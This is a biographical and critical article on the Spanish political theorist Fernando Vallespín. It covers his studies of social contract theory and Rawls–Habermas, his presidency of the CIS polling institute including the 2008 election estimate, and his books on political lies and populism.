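# Fernando Vallespín: political theorist, president of Spain's public polling institute and El País columnist

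## Training and academic work in political theory, to 2000

Fernando Vallespín Oña is a Spanish political theorist and professor of political science at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid (UAM). He was president of the Centro de Investigaciones Sociológicas (CIS), the state institute that surveys Spanish public opinion, from May 2004 to May 2008, according to the CIS's gallery of its presidents. He has written a column in the newspaper El País since October 2000, with a break during his CIS presidency.

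Vallespín's field, political theory, is the part of political science that studies ideas such as justice, power and democracy, and the history of thought about them. Much of his early work concerns social contract theory, the view that political authority or principles of justice are valid if people would agree to them under suitable conditions. By 2000 he was also writing about the public sphere, the places and media in which citizens exchange information and argue about common affairs.

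In a resolution dated 28 October 1992, the rector of the UAM appointed him *catedrático*, or full professor, of political and administrative science after a competition on merits (BOE 1992). The notice covers only this post, so it may not have been his first chair. He joined a department that combined public law, political science and legal philosophy. According to a note from the Universidad de Oviedo, which invited him to lecture, he also served at the UAM as vice-rector for culture, head of the political science department and director of the Centro de Teoría Política. The note also lists visiting posts at Harvard, Heidelberg, Frankfurt and Veracruz and in Malaysia, all without dates. Neither Oviedo nor the CIS gives his degrees or the subject of his doctorate, so his earliest publications are the best guide to his training.

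### The social contract, old and new

That was an article about John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) had revived academic interest in the social contract. *El neocontractualismo de «A Theory of Justice», de John Rawls* (Alba Tercedor and Vallespín, 1979) introduced Spanish readers to the book and to the mostly English-language literature around it. Carlos Alba had taken courses on Rawls at Yale. He and Vallespín attributed the book's success partly to Rawls's return to substantive questions about justice, after a long period in which English-speaking philosophers had preferred logic and the analysis of language. They thought politics mattered as much, because the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War had shaken American institutions and Rawls offered principles by which to judge and reform them.

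Vallespín then turned to the seventeenth century, because he thought the revival of contract theory was a good reason to ask what the older theory had been for. In *Contrato social y orden burgués*, Vallespín (1984) argues that Thomas Hobbes applied the method of the new natural science to politics. Hobbes breaks the state down into individuals, looks for the laws that move them, and puts it together again. Individuals pursue what attracts them and avoid what repels them, above all death. They need power to satisfy their needs, and power is comparative, since the value of a person's power depends on what others would give to use it. Because even the weakest can kill the strongest, everyone has reason to fear everyone else. Since each person also has a natural right to anything that helps them survive, the result is a war of all against all, which only an authority with sufficient power can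 end.

Vallespín holds that Hobbes's "state of nature" did not need to have existed. Hobbes asks his readers to imagine men who have just sprung from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and without ties to one another. Vallespín reads this as a thought experiment about what would follow if there were no sovereign, from which one can work out the powers a sovereign must have. He keeps to this reading while conceding that Hobbes saw something similar among some peoples of America, and that contract theorists often struggled to separate the idea from actual history.

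He considers the effect on legitimacy the most important part of the contract model. In the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, society and authority arose together by nature. A people as a whole might make a pact about its laws, but nobody had to explain why rulers should exist. Hobbes made each individual a party to the pact, and from then on power itself needed a justification. Vallespín, drawing on the German philosopher Manfred Riedel, calls this the Copernican revolution of political science.

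The other half of the argument concerns the "bourgeois order" of his title. On his account, contract theory expressed the outlook of a rising class that had broken with tradition and wanted to build a world out of its own reason. People pursuing private gain need to predict how others will act, and general laws that applied to everybody made that possible. In John Locke's work, the right to preserve oneself becomes a right to property. This link between theory and class explains why contract theory appealed to certain people at a certain time. It does not settle whether the theory is sound, and Vallespín does not claim that it does. He wants to move back and forth between the theory as a system and the society that produced it.

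His first book, *Nuevas teorías del Contrato Social* (1985), brought the subject up to date and compared three Americans: Rawls, the philosopher Robert Nozick and the economist James Buchanan. All three ask what people would accept, or could not reasonably object to, if the existing rules were absent. They disagree about what those people know, what they already own and what agreement is supposed to achieve.

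Rawls has the parties choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, talents, generation or idea of a good life, so nobody can bend the principles in their own favour. Since they cannot estimate the odds of ending up rich or poor, Rawls thinks they would follow the *maximin* rule and choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. They would agree first on equal basic liberties, then on fair equality of opportunity, and then on the "difference principle", which permits only those inequalities that most benefit the least advantaged. The order is strict, so a gain in income cannot justify a loss of basic liberty.

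Nozick starts from Locke's idea that people in the state of nature already hold rights to their lives, bodies and property. As they seek protection for those rights, a state can emerge without anybody planning it. People consent to individual exchanges rather than to a founding contract in the usual sense. A minimal state that guards against force, theft and fraud is legitimate because it could arise without violating anyone's rights. Whether a distribution is just depends on its history. If people acquired their holdings fairly and passed them on voluntarily, the result is just, however unequal.

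Buchanan is closer to Hobbes. In his version, people know who they are and how strong they are. Without law, they divide their effort between producing, stealing and guarding until nobody can gain by changing the mix. The legal theorist Miguel Ángel Rodilla, who compares the same three writers in *Buchanan, Nozick, Rawls*, builds his account of Buchanan around this "natural equilibrium" and the "natural distribution" that goes with it. From that point, everybody can do better by agreeing to disarm and respect one another's property. This constitutional contract creates a "protective state" to enforce those rights. A "productive state" then supplies public goods such as roads, under rules set by the contract. For Buchanan, agreement is the only test of whether an outcome is fair.

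Rawls and Nozick judge a redistributive tax differently. Suppose one person earns 100 and another 10. A tax of 30 per cent moves 30 from the first to the second and leaves them with 70 and 40. At 40 per cent the high earner works less and makes only 70, so the tax yields 28 and they end up with 42 and 38. Rawls favours the lower rate because it leaves the poorer person with 40 instead of 38, even though the result is less equal. He would favour it over no tax for the same reason. Nozick's judgment does not depend on these figures. In his view, if the 100 came from honest work and free exchange, both taxes take what belongs to somebody else, and only a past injustice that calls for repair could change that.

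For Buchanan, the relevant figures are what each person would have without a state. Suppose the high earner would keep 60 after paying guards and losing some to theft, and the poor person would have 25. Both would gain from an agreement that left them with 70 and 40, so both could sign it. If the high earner were strong enough to keep 80 without a state, they would reject any tax above 20. On this view, the poor person's claim depends on what they could threaten or withhold, which many readers struggle to see as justice. Buchanan's defenders can answer that an agreement that ignores bargaining strength will not last.

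Vallespín had published his judgement of two of the three before the book. Alba Tercedor and Vallespín admired the rigour of Rawls's construction but denied that it was as general as he claimed. They described it as a particular theory, the liberal democratic one, and as the ideological wrapping that American society needed. They suggested that the people behind the veil of ignorance choose as they do because Rawls has given them the socialisation that prevails in Western democracies. They also reported a Marxist version of this criticism, that the difference principle assumes a society without serious class conflict. They thought Robert Paul Wolff's book on Rawls was the most complete then available, and Wolff held that formal models of rational choice could not support the argument Rawls based on them.

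Rawls's later work supports the charge that his theory was less universal than it seemed. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he presented it as a theory for democratic societies, drawn from ideas in their public culture. He did not regard this as a defeat, since a theory that starts from a democratic public's convictions can still be used to show where that public falls short.

Alba and Vallespín treated Nozick much more harshly. They found his claims surprising and thought he stretched individual rights until the theory ended in absurdity, above all in its closing vision of a minimal state as a framework in which people could try out any number of utopias. This criticism is hasty, because Nozick has an argument that does not depend on the utopia. He argues that any fixed pattern of distribution will break down as soon as people spend their money as they like, so a state can preserve the pattern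 only by continually interfering. Someone who rejects that conclusion has to explain why such interference is acceptable, or why property rights were never as strong as Nozick assumes. The 1979 article mentions Buchanan only in passing, for his Hobbesian interpretation of Rawls. As late as 1984 Vallespín still named only Rawls and Nozick when he referred to the revival of contract theory, and Buchanan, an economist, first received equal treatment in the book.

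### The *Historia de la Teoría Política*

Vallespín's largest project of these years was a six-volume history of political theory, which he edited for the Madrid publisher Alianza. Volumes I and II came out in 1990, and the next three followed, one a year. The last volume appears under both 1994 and 1995 on his own list of works at the Real Academia de Ciencias Morales y Políticas (*Publicaciones*).

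He wrote an introduction to each volume, and their titles show the plan. The second volume deals with the state and modern political theory, the third with the Enlightenment, liberalism and nationalism, the fourth with "the radicalised Enlightenment", and the fifth with "rejection and distrust" of the Enlightenment project. The sixth covers political theory "today". So from the third volume on, he arranged the material largely by how thinkers responded to the Enlightenment's confidence in reason. This gives a long collective work a connecting narrative, at some risk of presenting every author as taking part in the same dispute.

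Volume I contains his 34-page chapter on method, a subject he returned to in a 1992 article and a 1995 essay on Quentin Skinner and the Cambridge School. Historians of ideas disagreed about how to read old texts. Skinner, a British historian, held that publishing a political text is an act, and that the historian must work out what the author was doing by identifying which opponents the author was answering and which conventions the author was accepting or twisting. On this view, it makes little sense to look to Hobbes for answers to our problems. Leo Strauss, a German-born philosopher who taught in Chicago, held instead that the great texts address permanent questions, and that readers should be prepared to learn from them that present-day beliefs are mistaken.

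Vallespín's own approach in the 1984 article lies somewhere between them. He insists on social and historical context, but emphasizes class and economic order more than the verbal conventions that interested Skinner. He also wants the past to be useful, and borrows from the German theorist Bernard Willms the idea that the history of political thought helps a society understand its present disorders, much as recovered memories help a patient. Skinner would have suspected anachronism here. That is a real danger, but a historian who chooses to study Hobbes because of Rawls can still read Hobbes on Hobbes's own terms.

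The second volume has 54 pages on Hobbes, in a chapter on the political theory of the English Revolution. Vallespín has stayed more faithful to Hobbes than to any other classic author, and in 2021 he published a book on truth and politics in *Leviathan*. Fernández Leost reviewed the book in *Retóricas del Leviatán* (2023).

For the fifth volume he wrote on Strauss and Eric Voegelin under the heading of a return to the classical tradition. Both men left Central Europe for the United States in the 1930s, and both believed that political scientists who confined themselves to facts had given up the question that mattered, what a good political order is. Strauss blamed the modern break with classical natural right, while Voegelin thought modern ideologies transferred the promise of religious salvation to history. Vallespín had already drawn on Strauss in 1984, without sharing his nostalgia, for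 the observation that natural law used to be an objective measure, independent of human will, and that the moderns turned it into a set of claims that individuals make.

In the sixth volume, he and Elena García-Guitián covered Friedrich Hayek, Raymond Aron and Isaiah Berlin, and he wrote alone on Niklas Luhmann, whose theory he labelled "the other postmodernity". Luhmann, a German sociologist, described modern society as a collection of systems, such as law, the economy, science and politics, that each work by their own criteria. Courts sort conduct into legal and illegal, markets register payments, and neither can directly control the other. Politics cannot steer the other systems from above either. A government can pass a law or raise a tax, but the economy will respond in its own terms, as when the high earner described above worked less.

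If Luhmann is right that states have only a limited ability to steer society, contract theory has a problem that none of its three modern versions addresses. They describe what citizens would agree to and assume that a state could then carry out the agreement. An obvious reply is that even limited steering matters, because tax rates and welfare systems differ greatly between countries and these differences have large effects on how people live.

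### Rawls and Habermas

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offered a different way to continue the contract tradition, replacing an imagined choice with actual discussion. In his view, a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a debate free of coercion and open to all. Vallespín first compared Habermas with Rawls in 1984, in an article on "dialogical rationality" that he wrote with his colleague Rafael del Águila. Rawls and Habermas debated each other in *The Journal of Philosophy* in March 1995. Vallespín responded that September with "Diálogo entre gigantes" ("Dialogue between giants") in the Spanish review *Claves de Razón Práctica*. He then contributed an essay to the Spanish edition of the exchange, *Debate sobre el liberalismo político* (1998).

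He called that essay "Una disputa de familia" ("A family dispute"). Habermas had used the phrase for his disagreement with Rawls, and Vallespín applied it to the whole debate. Habermas and Rawls belong to the same Kantian family because both treat persons as free and equal, and both look for a procedure that such persons could accept, instead of deriving justice from religion or from one account of the good life. Alba Tercedor and Vallespín had already identified Kant's influence behind the veil of ignorance, though in Rawls's peculiar version, which kept the moral force of Kant's distinctions and moved them into an empirical theory.

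Habermas was close to Rawls in outlook but had three objections to his theory. The first was that the veil of ignorance imposes an impartiality that citizens ought to reach themselves. Habermas thought they should reach it by taking up each other's viewpoints in real argument, which people who know nothing about themselves cannot do. He also thought that Rawls blurred the difference between a theory that citizens happen to accept and one that they have good reason to accept. Finally, he objected that Rawls's theory is not democratic enough, because it fixes the basic liberties at the start and so leaves later citizens with the most important decisions already made.

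Rawls replied that the veil is only a device that any reader can use to test their convictions, and that the real discussion takes place among citizens, who may always revise the result. He also argued that his own theory tried to stay within politics and leave people's religions and philosophies alone, whereas Habermas relied on a general philosophy of reason and language that many reasonable citizens do not hold. He added that no procedure guarantees a just outcome. Even a fair debate can end in an unjust law, so citizens need some standard of justice besides the debate.

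Rawls and Habermas differ mainly over how much a philosopher may settle in advance. In the tax example, Rawls believes that theory can supply the standard, the position of the least advantaged, and leaves legislators to find the rate. Habermas would limit the philosopher to setting out the conditions of a fair debate and let citizens choose the standard too. His theory therefore depends much more on the state of the public sphere. If the media distort the argument or some groups are never heard, the outcome loses its claim to legitimacy. "Family dispute" describes their shared premises well but understates this difference.

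### Translations

Vallespín also translated books into Spanish. In 1984 he published a translation of *Thinking*, the first volume of Hannah Arendt's *The Life of the Mind*, in which she asks what people do when they think and whether the habit of thinking can keep them from doing evil. In 1993 he published a translation of Luhmann's *Politische Theorie im Wohlfahrtsstaat*, a study of politics in the welfare state, for which he also wrote an introduction.

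Vallespín's last two translations of the decade are about how democracies work in practice. In 1998 he translated *The Principles of Representative Government* by the French theorist Bernard Manin, who argues that the founders of representative government set it up as an alternative to Athenian democracy, which filled most offices by lot. Manin says elections always favour people who stand out in some way, at first through local standing, then through party membership and most recently through skill with the media. He calls the latest stage "audience democracy", in which voters respond to leaders and media appearances more than to party programmes. In 1999 Vallespín translated *On Democracy* by the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who measures existing systems against demanding criteria such as effective participation, equal votes and citizens' control of the agenda. That November,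 Vallespín, Dahl and the Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori shared the byline of a piece in *Claves* on the future of democracy.

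## Globalisation and the CIS presidency, 2000 to 2008

### *El futuro de la política*

In *El futuro de la política* (2000), written for a general audience, Vallespín asked what politics could still do if globalisation had tightened the limits on government that Luhmann described. He rejected both the view that economic forces leave governments no choice and the view that enough willpower can reshape a society. Óscar Ortiz Herrero, a doctoral student at Vallespín's university, went through the argument chapter by chapter in a review headed *Vallespín, Fernando*. He noted, as Vallespín had in his introduction, that the book's tone was cold and descriptive almost to the end.

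Vallespín used "globalisation" to mean the spread of social relations beyond their old territorial limits until they cover the whole world. He dated its beginnings to the voyages of discovery and thought that Keynesian policy and the Cold War had slowed it for part of the twentieth century. Information technology then changed its character. On this point he followed the sociologist Manuel Castells, who distinguished an economy in which people accumulate capital all over the world, which has existed for centuries, from one that can work as a single unit in real time. Vallespín preferred to speak of "globalisations", because the process has gone much further in finance than elsewhere and its effects vary from place to place.

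His account of the state depends on a distinction between sovereignty and autonomy. A sovereign state can make law within its territory, and other states recognise its right to do so. An autonomous state can shape its society through its political decisions. Vallespín thought the legal basis of sovereignty was largely intact and the loss of autonomy was more serious. For example, a parliament may still be entitled to set any tax on companies, but it will hesitate to set a high one if companies can easily leave. He also pointed to organised crime, international terrorism and the cost of the welfare state as problems that governments could no longer manage alone. At home, they increasingly settled policy by bargaining with unions, employers and professional associations.

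Vallespín thought the state still had a role, but that it should give fewer orders and negotiate more, bringing together the groups and governments whose help it needed for each problem. He also thought it should keep the final say in emergencies and deadlocks and continue to represent the general interest. On this view, a government that hands some of its powers to a supranational body is using its power to get something it could not get alone.

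Vallespín also diagnosed a return of local and national identities. Employers in a global economy want people who adapt at once, so careers no longer give people much continuity, and they look for it in a community instead. He understood the attraction but feared that it would end in ethnic exclusion. He wanted a common citizenship in which people with different identities could all take part. He thought politics had to overcome both the worldwide pursuit of profit and what he called ethnic "neo-tribalism", and that only deliberate collective action could achieve this.

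That requires citizens who take part, and Vallespín was pessimistic about them. He described a passive public, parties absorbed into the state, election campaigns run as marketing, and media that present politics as a series of personal attacks. This is close to Manin's audience democracy, and such damage to the public sphere is especially serious for Habermas's theory. Vallespín also warned that if every party with a chance of winning offers much the same policies, real opposition may form outside the democratic system and against it.

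Ortiz Herrero agreed with most of this diagnosis, but he thought that Vallespín overstated how far globalisation constrained governments. He argued that only finance had changed radically, that most economic activity still took place within national borders, and that states could regulate capital markets if they had to. The financial crisis of 2008 partly supports his view, since governments rescued banks and then tightened the rules on them. He also thought that Vallespín paid too little attention to the arrest of Augusto Pinochet and the Kosovo war, which had affected sovereignty in law as well as in practice, and that he gave human rights too little weight in an account centred on technology and markets.

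His more damaging objection is to the remedy. Organised groups have very unequal resources, so a government that has to bargain with them may end up deferring to the strongest, and then it is hard to see how it still represents everybody. Vallespín can reply that the state keeps the last word, but a government that depends on these groups to carry out its policies risks losing their cooperation whenever it overrules them. Ortiz Herrero also noticed that Vallespín promises in the introduction to give citizens a larger role, but proposes no reforms in the chapters that would do so. He had a point, because a state that negotiates with experts and associations has, if anything, less need of ordinary citizens.

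A new edition of the book in 2003 has an epilogue on the international scene since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Vallespín's list of works at the Real Academia de Ciencias Morales y Políticas. He had already written an article on the "clash of cultures" for *Claves* in December 2001.

### The CIS and its president

Vallespín became president of the CIS in the spring of 2004. The institute began in 1963, under the Franco dictatorship, as the Instituto de la Opinión Pública, and took its present name in 1977. A 1990 law turned it from a government directorate into an autonomous body under the Ministry of the Presidency, with its own legal personality and assets. A 1995 law strengthened its ties to parliament and public access to its data.

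The Council of Ministers nevertheless appoints and removes the CIS president, on a proposal from the Minister of the Presidency, under the current consolidated text of the BOE's *Real Decreto 1214/1997* (1997). The decree sets no fixed term and requires no vote in parliament. In practice, new presidents arrived in May of 1996, 2000, 2004 and 2008, each time about two months after a general election, even when the same party had stayed in power. Vallespín's appointment is dated 30 April 2004, within weeks of the Socialist José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero becoming prime minister.

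The CIS president's independence depends on professional standing and on rules about what the CIS must do with its results. The *Memoria de actividades año 2004*, the CIS's annual report to parliament, sets out these rules. Parliament receives provisional results on voting intention and on the popularity of parties and leaders within 15 days of the end of fieldwork and data entry. Anyone can obtain the complete results of a survey within three months. The exception is surveys that the CIS carries out for another public body, which owns the data and can keep them out of the archive for up to a year.

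These rules make it difficult to hide an unwelcome result. They do much less to control which questions the CIS asks, because the president draws up the annual research programme. An advisory council of up to eleven social scientists comments on it, but the president appoints the members, five of them on the proposal of the universities' council. Vallespín replaced the whole council in October 2004. He does not seem to have tried to fill it with government allies. One new member, José María Maravall, had been a Socialist education minister, but another, Julio Iglesias de Ussel, had served in the conservative government that had just lost office. Two others, Luis González Seara and Juan Díez Nicolás, had run the institute.

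### Four years of surveys

The CIS is best known for its barometer, a survey of about 2,500 people that it runs almost every month. The questions on the economy, politics and the country's main problems stay largely the same so that researchers can follow changes over decades, and each survey also includes a set of questions on another subject. The CIS also runs election surveys and single-topic studies, and does work for ministries, regions and universities.

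| Year | Studies | Face-to-face interviews | Telephone interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 34 | 98,253 | 7,500 |
| 2005 | 41 | 105,794 | 6,100 |
| 2007 | 77 | 126,590 | 9,250 |
| 2008 | 34 | 97,944 | 2,000 |

Vallespín ran the CIS for only part of the first and last of these years. Going by its running totals, the CIS carried out about thirty studies in 2006. The number jumped in 2007, mostly because of the electoral calendar. According to the CIS's *Memoria de actividades año 2007*, 37 of that year's studies were electoral, including surveys before and after the elections in thirteen regions.

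Some of the subjects were related to the government's plans. The CIS asked about homosexuality in June 2004, a year before parliament legalised same-sex marriage, and about recognition for victims of the Civil War in October 2005, two years before the law on it. It also surveyed opinion on a penalty-points driving licence and new smoking rules shortly before both came into force. A state institute can reasonably do this, since legislators ought to know what people think, but it gives ministers an interest in what the CIS asks and when.

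Other CIS studies covered subjects close to Vallespín's own. The CIS ran a survey on globalisation and human rights in October 2004 and another on globalisation and international relations in 2005. That year it also commissioned a qualitative study of globalisation from the political scientist Joan Subirats, after doing no qualitative work in 2004. In 2007 it studied the quality of democracy with a research institute in Andalusia, and the internet and political participation with the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona.

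According to the CIS's *Memoria de actividades año 2005*, a regional barometer that year had 10,547 respondents. Spain has seventeen autonomous regions, and a national sample of 2,500, divided in proportion to population, includes fewer than twenty people from La Rioja, too few to describe opinion there. A sample of 10,547 averages about 620 people per region, which gives a margin of error of roughly four percentage points if the sample behaves like a simple random one.

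Vallespín also changed some of the staff. Joan Font, from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, took over the research department in March 2005, and Teresa Peña took over publications two months later. The secretary general, in post since 1988, and the head of the data archive, in post since 1998, stayed. The CIS continued to publish its journal, the *Revista Española de Investigaciones Sociológicas*, and several book series, and by 2007 it had added one on elections.

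The CIS also did a lot of less visible work on survey methods. Before the Galician election of June 2005, it interviewed 1,600 people at home and had a contractor interview another 1,600 by telephone. That year it also commissioned a study of techniques for predicting turnout and votes, and in 2007 it tested how the format of a question affects the answers.

In 2007, during Vallespín's term, the CIS also asked Spaniards what they thought of polls. The study, number 2676, combined 1,500 interviews in person with 1,500 by telephone and 500 over the internet. His successor, Belén Barreiro, reported some of the results in a speech, *Diez tesis sobre las encuestas demoscópicas* (CIS, 2010). She called the research masochistic, since 58 per cent said that they did not trust polls. The true figure may be higher, because people who distrust pollsters are probably less willing to talk to one. Yet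 85 per cent believed that respondents answer sincerely, which suggests that much of the distrust is of the people who conduct and publish polls.

The CIS later made its work easier to check. In Vallespín's years, people who wanted archive material applied on a standard form and received an estimate of the cost. Barreiro said in the speech that since January 2009 anyone has been able to download the full data files for free and use them to produce a rival estimate.

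### The estimate for March 2008

A government pollster's vote estimates attract the most suspicion because analysts adjust the raw answers to produce them. Barreiro gave two reasons for these adjustments. About a fifth of respondents will not say how they intend to vote, so analysts assign many of them a party based on their past vote or sympathies. The votes people recall also do not match the last election result, so analysts weight the sample until they do. If half the respondents recall voting for a party that won 40 per cent, for example, each of them counts as 0.8 of a person.

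The CIS interviewed 18,221 people between 21 January and 4 February 2008 for the general election of 9 March, according to the technical notes in its *Preelectoral y postelectoral elecciones generales y al Parlamento de Andalucía, 2008*. In its *Estimación de voto* (2008), the CIS printed the raw answers beside the estimate and warned that other models could produce different figures. It recalculated the raw answers in the table to leave out people who gave no answer, did not know or expected to abstain.

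| Party | Raw answers (%) | CIS estimate (%) | Result (%) | Estimated seats | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSOE (Socialists, in government) | 47.8 | 40.2 | 43.9 | 158–163 | 169 |
| PP (conservatives, in opposition) | 32.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 153–157 | 154 |

The CIS put the winning party first and had the conservatives' seats within its range, but it underestimated the Socialists by 3.7 points and at least six seats. With so many interviews, chance alone would rarely produce an error of more than about one point, so the error had another cause. The Socialist result comes from Ricardo Montoro's *Análisis de las elecciones generales de 2008*, and the seats won come from the election database ElectionGuide.

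The CIS needed to adjust the raw answers, which gave the Socialists a 15-point lead, against a real margin of four. But it reduced that lead to 1.5 points, which was too much. Part of the difference may also be due to voters changing their minds in the five weeks between the last interview and the vote. Pallares and Muñoz, in *Las elecciones generales de 2008 en España*, describe the preceding legislature as strongly polarised between the two main parties. Such polarisation gives supporters of small parties a reason to switch late. The results fit this explanation, as the left-wing coalition IU won two seats instead of the five or six the CIS had expected, and the Catalan party ERC won three instead of six.

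Other pollsters also saw a close race. According to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *General and senatorial elections in Spain 9th March 2008* (2008), the Socialists were ahead a month before the vote but their lead was shrinking. The CIS estimate erred against the Socialists, the opposite of what would be expected if the CIS had been flattering the government that appointed its president. A single election cannot show whether the CIS was biased, and a gloomy forecast can sometimes help a party by bringing out its voters. Still, the CIS also published the raw figures, which were far better for the Socialists than the estimate.

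Montoro's article gives some evidence of how the opposition regarded the institute. Montoro, Vallespín's predecessor under the conservatives, was writing for FAES, the foundation chaired by the former conservative prime minister José María Aznar. He based his analysis on the CIS's post-election survey of 6,083 people, which he called an enormously valuable instrument that nobody else in Spain provided publicly.

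### Publications in office

Vallespín gave up his newspaper column during these years but kept publishing elsewhere, sometimes on the policies of the government he served. In April 2005 a Japanese journal published his article on Zapatero and the Iraq war. That November he wrote in *Claves* about the Alliance of Civilisations, which Zapatero had proposed at the United Nations the year before. He also contributed a liberal account of immigrants' rights to a book from a Socialist publishing house. These publications were a little awkward given the neutrality expected of the CIS, but he had never written for one side only, and FAES had published his essays in 2001 and 2003.

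His work on Spanish society appeared mostly in 2008, the year he left the CIS. With Manuel Jiménez de Parga, a former president of the Constitutional Court, he edited *España Siglo XXI: La política*, for which he wrote an introduction on political actors and behaviour in Spain. He described recent social change for German readers in a chapter of *Spanien heute*, and also wrote a chapter in Galician on how Spanish citizens see public ethics. That same year he contributed an essay, "¿Vuelve el Leviatán?" ("Is Leviathan Coming Back?"), to a volume that the CIS published in honour of the sociologist Carlos Moya.

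## Books on truth, populism and intolerance, 2008 to 2021

### Posts after the CIS

In July 2008, two months after leaving the CIS, Vallespín became academic director of the Instituto Universitario de Investigación Ortega y Gasset, a postgraduate centre, according to the Universidad de Oviedo. The CIS lists him as academic director of the Fundación Ortega-Marañón, which includes the institute, from 2012 to 2015. These were probably two posts, because Javier Zamora Bonilla, who took up both in October 2016, lists them separately in a CV on the Universidad Complutense de Madrid's website.

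The foundation also publishes the magazine *Revista de Occidente*, runs centres for the study of the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset and the physician Gregorio Marañón, and teaches Spanish language and culture to foreigners. The Fundación Ortega-Marañón's *Memoria de actividades curso académico 2010-2011* (2017) has more than a hundred pages on the institute and far fewer on each of these activities, so the two jobs probably overlapped a good deal. Vallespín has kept his ties there, and the Fundación Ortega-Marañón's *Quien es quien en el equipo editorial* (2026), a list of journal editors and advisers, gives his affiliations as the foundation, the institute and the UAM.

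From 2014 to 2016 he sat on the executive of the International Political Science Association. He also made an online course for the association on political theory from Plato to Habermas. The CIS also lists him as a member of the Real Academia de Ciencias Morales y Políticas but does not say when he joined.

### *La mentira os hará libres*

The title of Vallespín's 2012 book, "The Lie Will Set You Free", reverses a line from John's Gospel. He argued that politicians hardly need to lie any more because they can deceive people by other means. Most citizens know political events only through the media, in words somebody has chosen, and whoever names an event most effectively also decides how others see it. This is framing, which means choosing words and emphasis that favour one reading of an issue. A government can call the same fall in spending a cut, an adjustment or a reform. None of these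 words is false, but each implies a different judgement. Parties therefore fight over descriptions more than programmes, in what Vallespín called a "war of definitions".

He thought democracy needed such disagreement. José Luis López González, a colleague at the UAM, follows the book's argument chapter by chapter in a review of the same title, *La mentira os hará libres. Realidad y ficción en la democracia* (2020). In Vallespín's view, democracy exists because nobody has access to the whole truth about politics. If there were one correct answer to every public question, experts could supply it and there would be no reason to vote. But citizens still need facts to base their opinions on, and when parties dispute the facts as well, people judge on a false basis.

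Vallespín did not think that exposing lies would solve the problem, according to another review headed *La mentira os hará libres* (Cavero Cano, 2013). If nobody denounces lies, they spread unchecked, but if journalists and opponents denounce them constantly, citizens conclude that everyone in politics is lying. He did not expect public debate to correct the errors either. The kind of debate Habermas had in mind requires people who might change their minds, and Vallespín thought that many now treated their opinions as possessions or matters of taste, and took any challenge to them as a personal attack.

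His main example is Greece. Greek voters elected George Papandreou's Socialists in 2009, but once the debt crisis broke out, the leading euro countries decided what the government could do. In the terms of *El futuro de la política*, Greece was still a sovereign state but had lost its autonomy. Vallespín concluded that the creditors had prevailed over the voters. Besides his complaint about framing, he also objected that citizens could argue about everything, including plain facts, except the economic order, which experts presented as beyond dispute. He thought elections under these conditions became a mere show.

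López González admires the book, but he points out that the Greek debt was a real problem. It kept getting worse, since more debt meant higher interest rates and less trust from the markets. For him the open question was who should pay. This distinction helps Vallespín's argument. How much a country owes and whether anyone will lend to it are matters of fact, but how to divide the cost between taxpayers, pensioners and banks is a political choice. A government that says it has no alternative uses the facts to hide that choice. López González gives a Spanish example from 2012, when the prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, raised value added tax from 18 to 21 per cent, reduced unemployment benefit and cancelled civil servants' Christmas bonus, and told parliament that he had no other option.

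Barbudo and Abellán Artacho, in *Democracia* (2012), found the book original and readable. But they objected that Vallespín takes general readers through Descartes, Foucault, Derrida, Wittgenstein, Heidegger and three others in four pages, which risks confusing the readers or caricaturing the philosophers. They also objected that he first suggests the difference between true and false may have disappeared from politics, and later treats this as a fact. Nor could they see why the lie would set anyone free, as the title says. The title is best read as ironic. People feel freer when no fact can contradict their opinions, and Vallespín writes on his last page that the worst lie is to imagine ourselves free after losing the ability to use our freedom.

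The objection about truth is harder to answer. If nobody in politics can tell true from false anymore, Vallespín cannot show that a politician has deceived anyone. He needs the weaker claim that the distinction still holds but has less and less influence on what people believe.

### Post-truth and the failed reset

Four years later, Vallespín looked back on this thesis in *Máriam Martínez-Bascuñán y Fernando Vallespín Oña conversan sobre la situación política global*, an interview with his colleague Martínez-Bascuñán published in December 2016, after the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump. She credited him with anticipating "post-truth", the condition in which political lies no longer matter. He replied that he had not gone far enough. He had foreseen the power of social networks and the return of emotion to politics, but not that people would simply accept direct lies. He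 said that politicians caught lying used to lose the public's trust, above all in English-speaking countries, but now often did not.

This was a little generous to the book, because its first chapter is called "The decline of the political lie" and crude lying had since made a comeback. His explanation has held up better than his prediction. People who already regard every statement as one party's version of events will treat a false one the same way, and proof that it is false will change few minds.

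In the interview he also suggested that the new emotional politics was partly a revolt against government by technicians, and that it had made all expert knowledge suspect. That fits what he had written about Greece. If ministers justify unpopular decisions by saying that experts leave them no choice, voters who hate those decisions have a reason to turn against the experts.

In between, he wrote a more practical book, *España: Reset* (2015), with Joan Subirats. They wrote it when new parties and the 15-M protest movement, which began in Spanish squares in May 2011, made large reforms seem possible. They diagnosed problems with political representation, the parties, the welfare state, the place of the regions and Spain's role in Europe, then proposed reforms. In a separate chapter published the same year, Vallespín called for parties to organise and run themselves democratically.

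By the end of 2016 he thought the moment had passed. Rajoy was prime minister again, and Vallespín said there had been continuity and no reset. He now believed that deep change required a constitutional reform agreed between the parties, and that expecting one soon was almost an illusion. But he saw some gains. People whose opponents had dismissed them as enemies of the system now held seats in its institutions, and Spain might develop a habit of making agreements, since no party could achieve much alone.

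### *Populismos*

Populism is politics that sets a unified people against an elite and claims to speak for that people. Vallespín and Martínez-Bascuñán wrote *Populismos* (2017) partly because they thought the word had come to be used too loosely. The adjective is easy to apply, since nearly every politician flatters voters during a campaign, but it is much harder to say what makes a whole movement populist. They borrowed Isaiah Berlin's comparison of the word to Cinderella's shoe, which many feet nearly fit while scholars keep looking for the one that fits perfectly.

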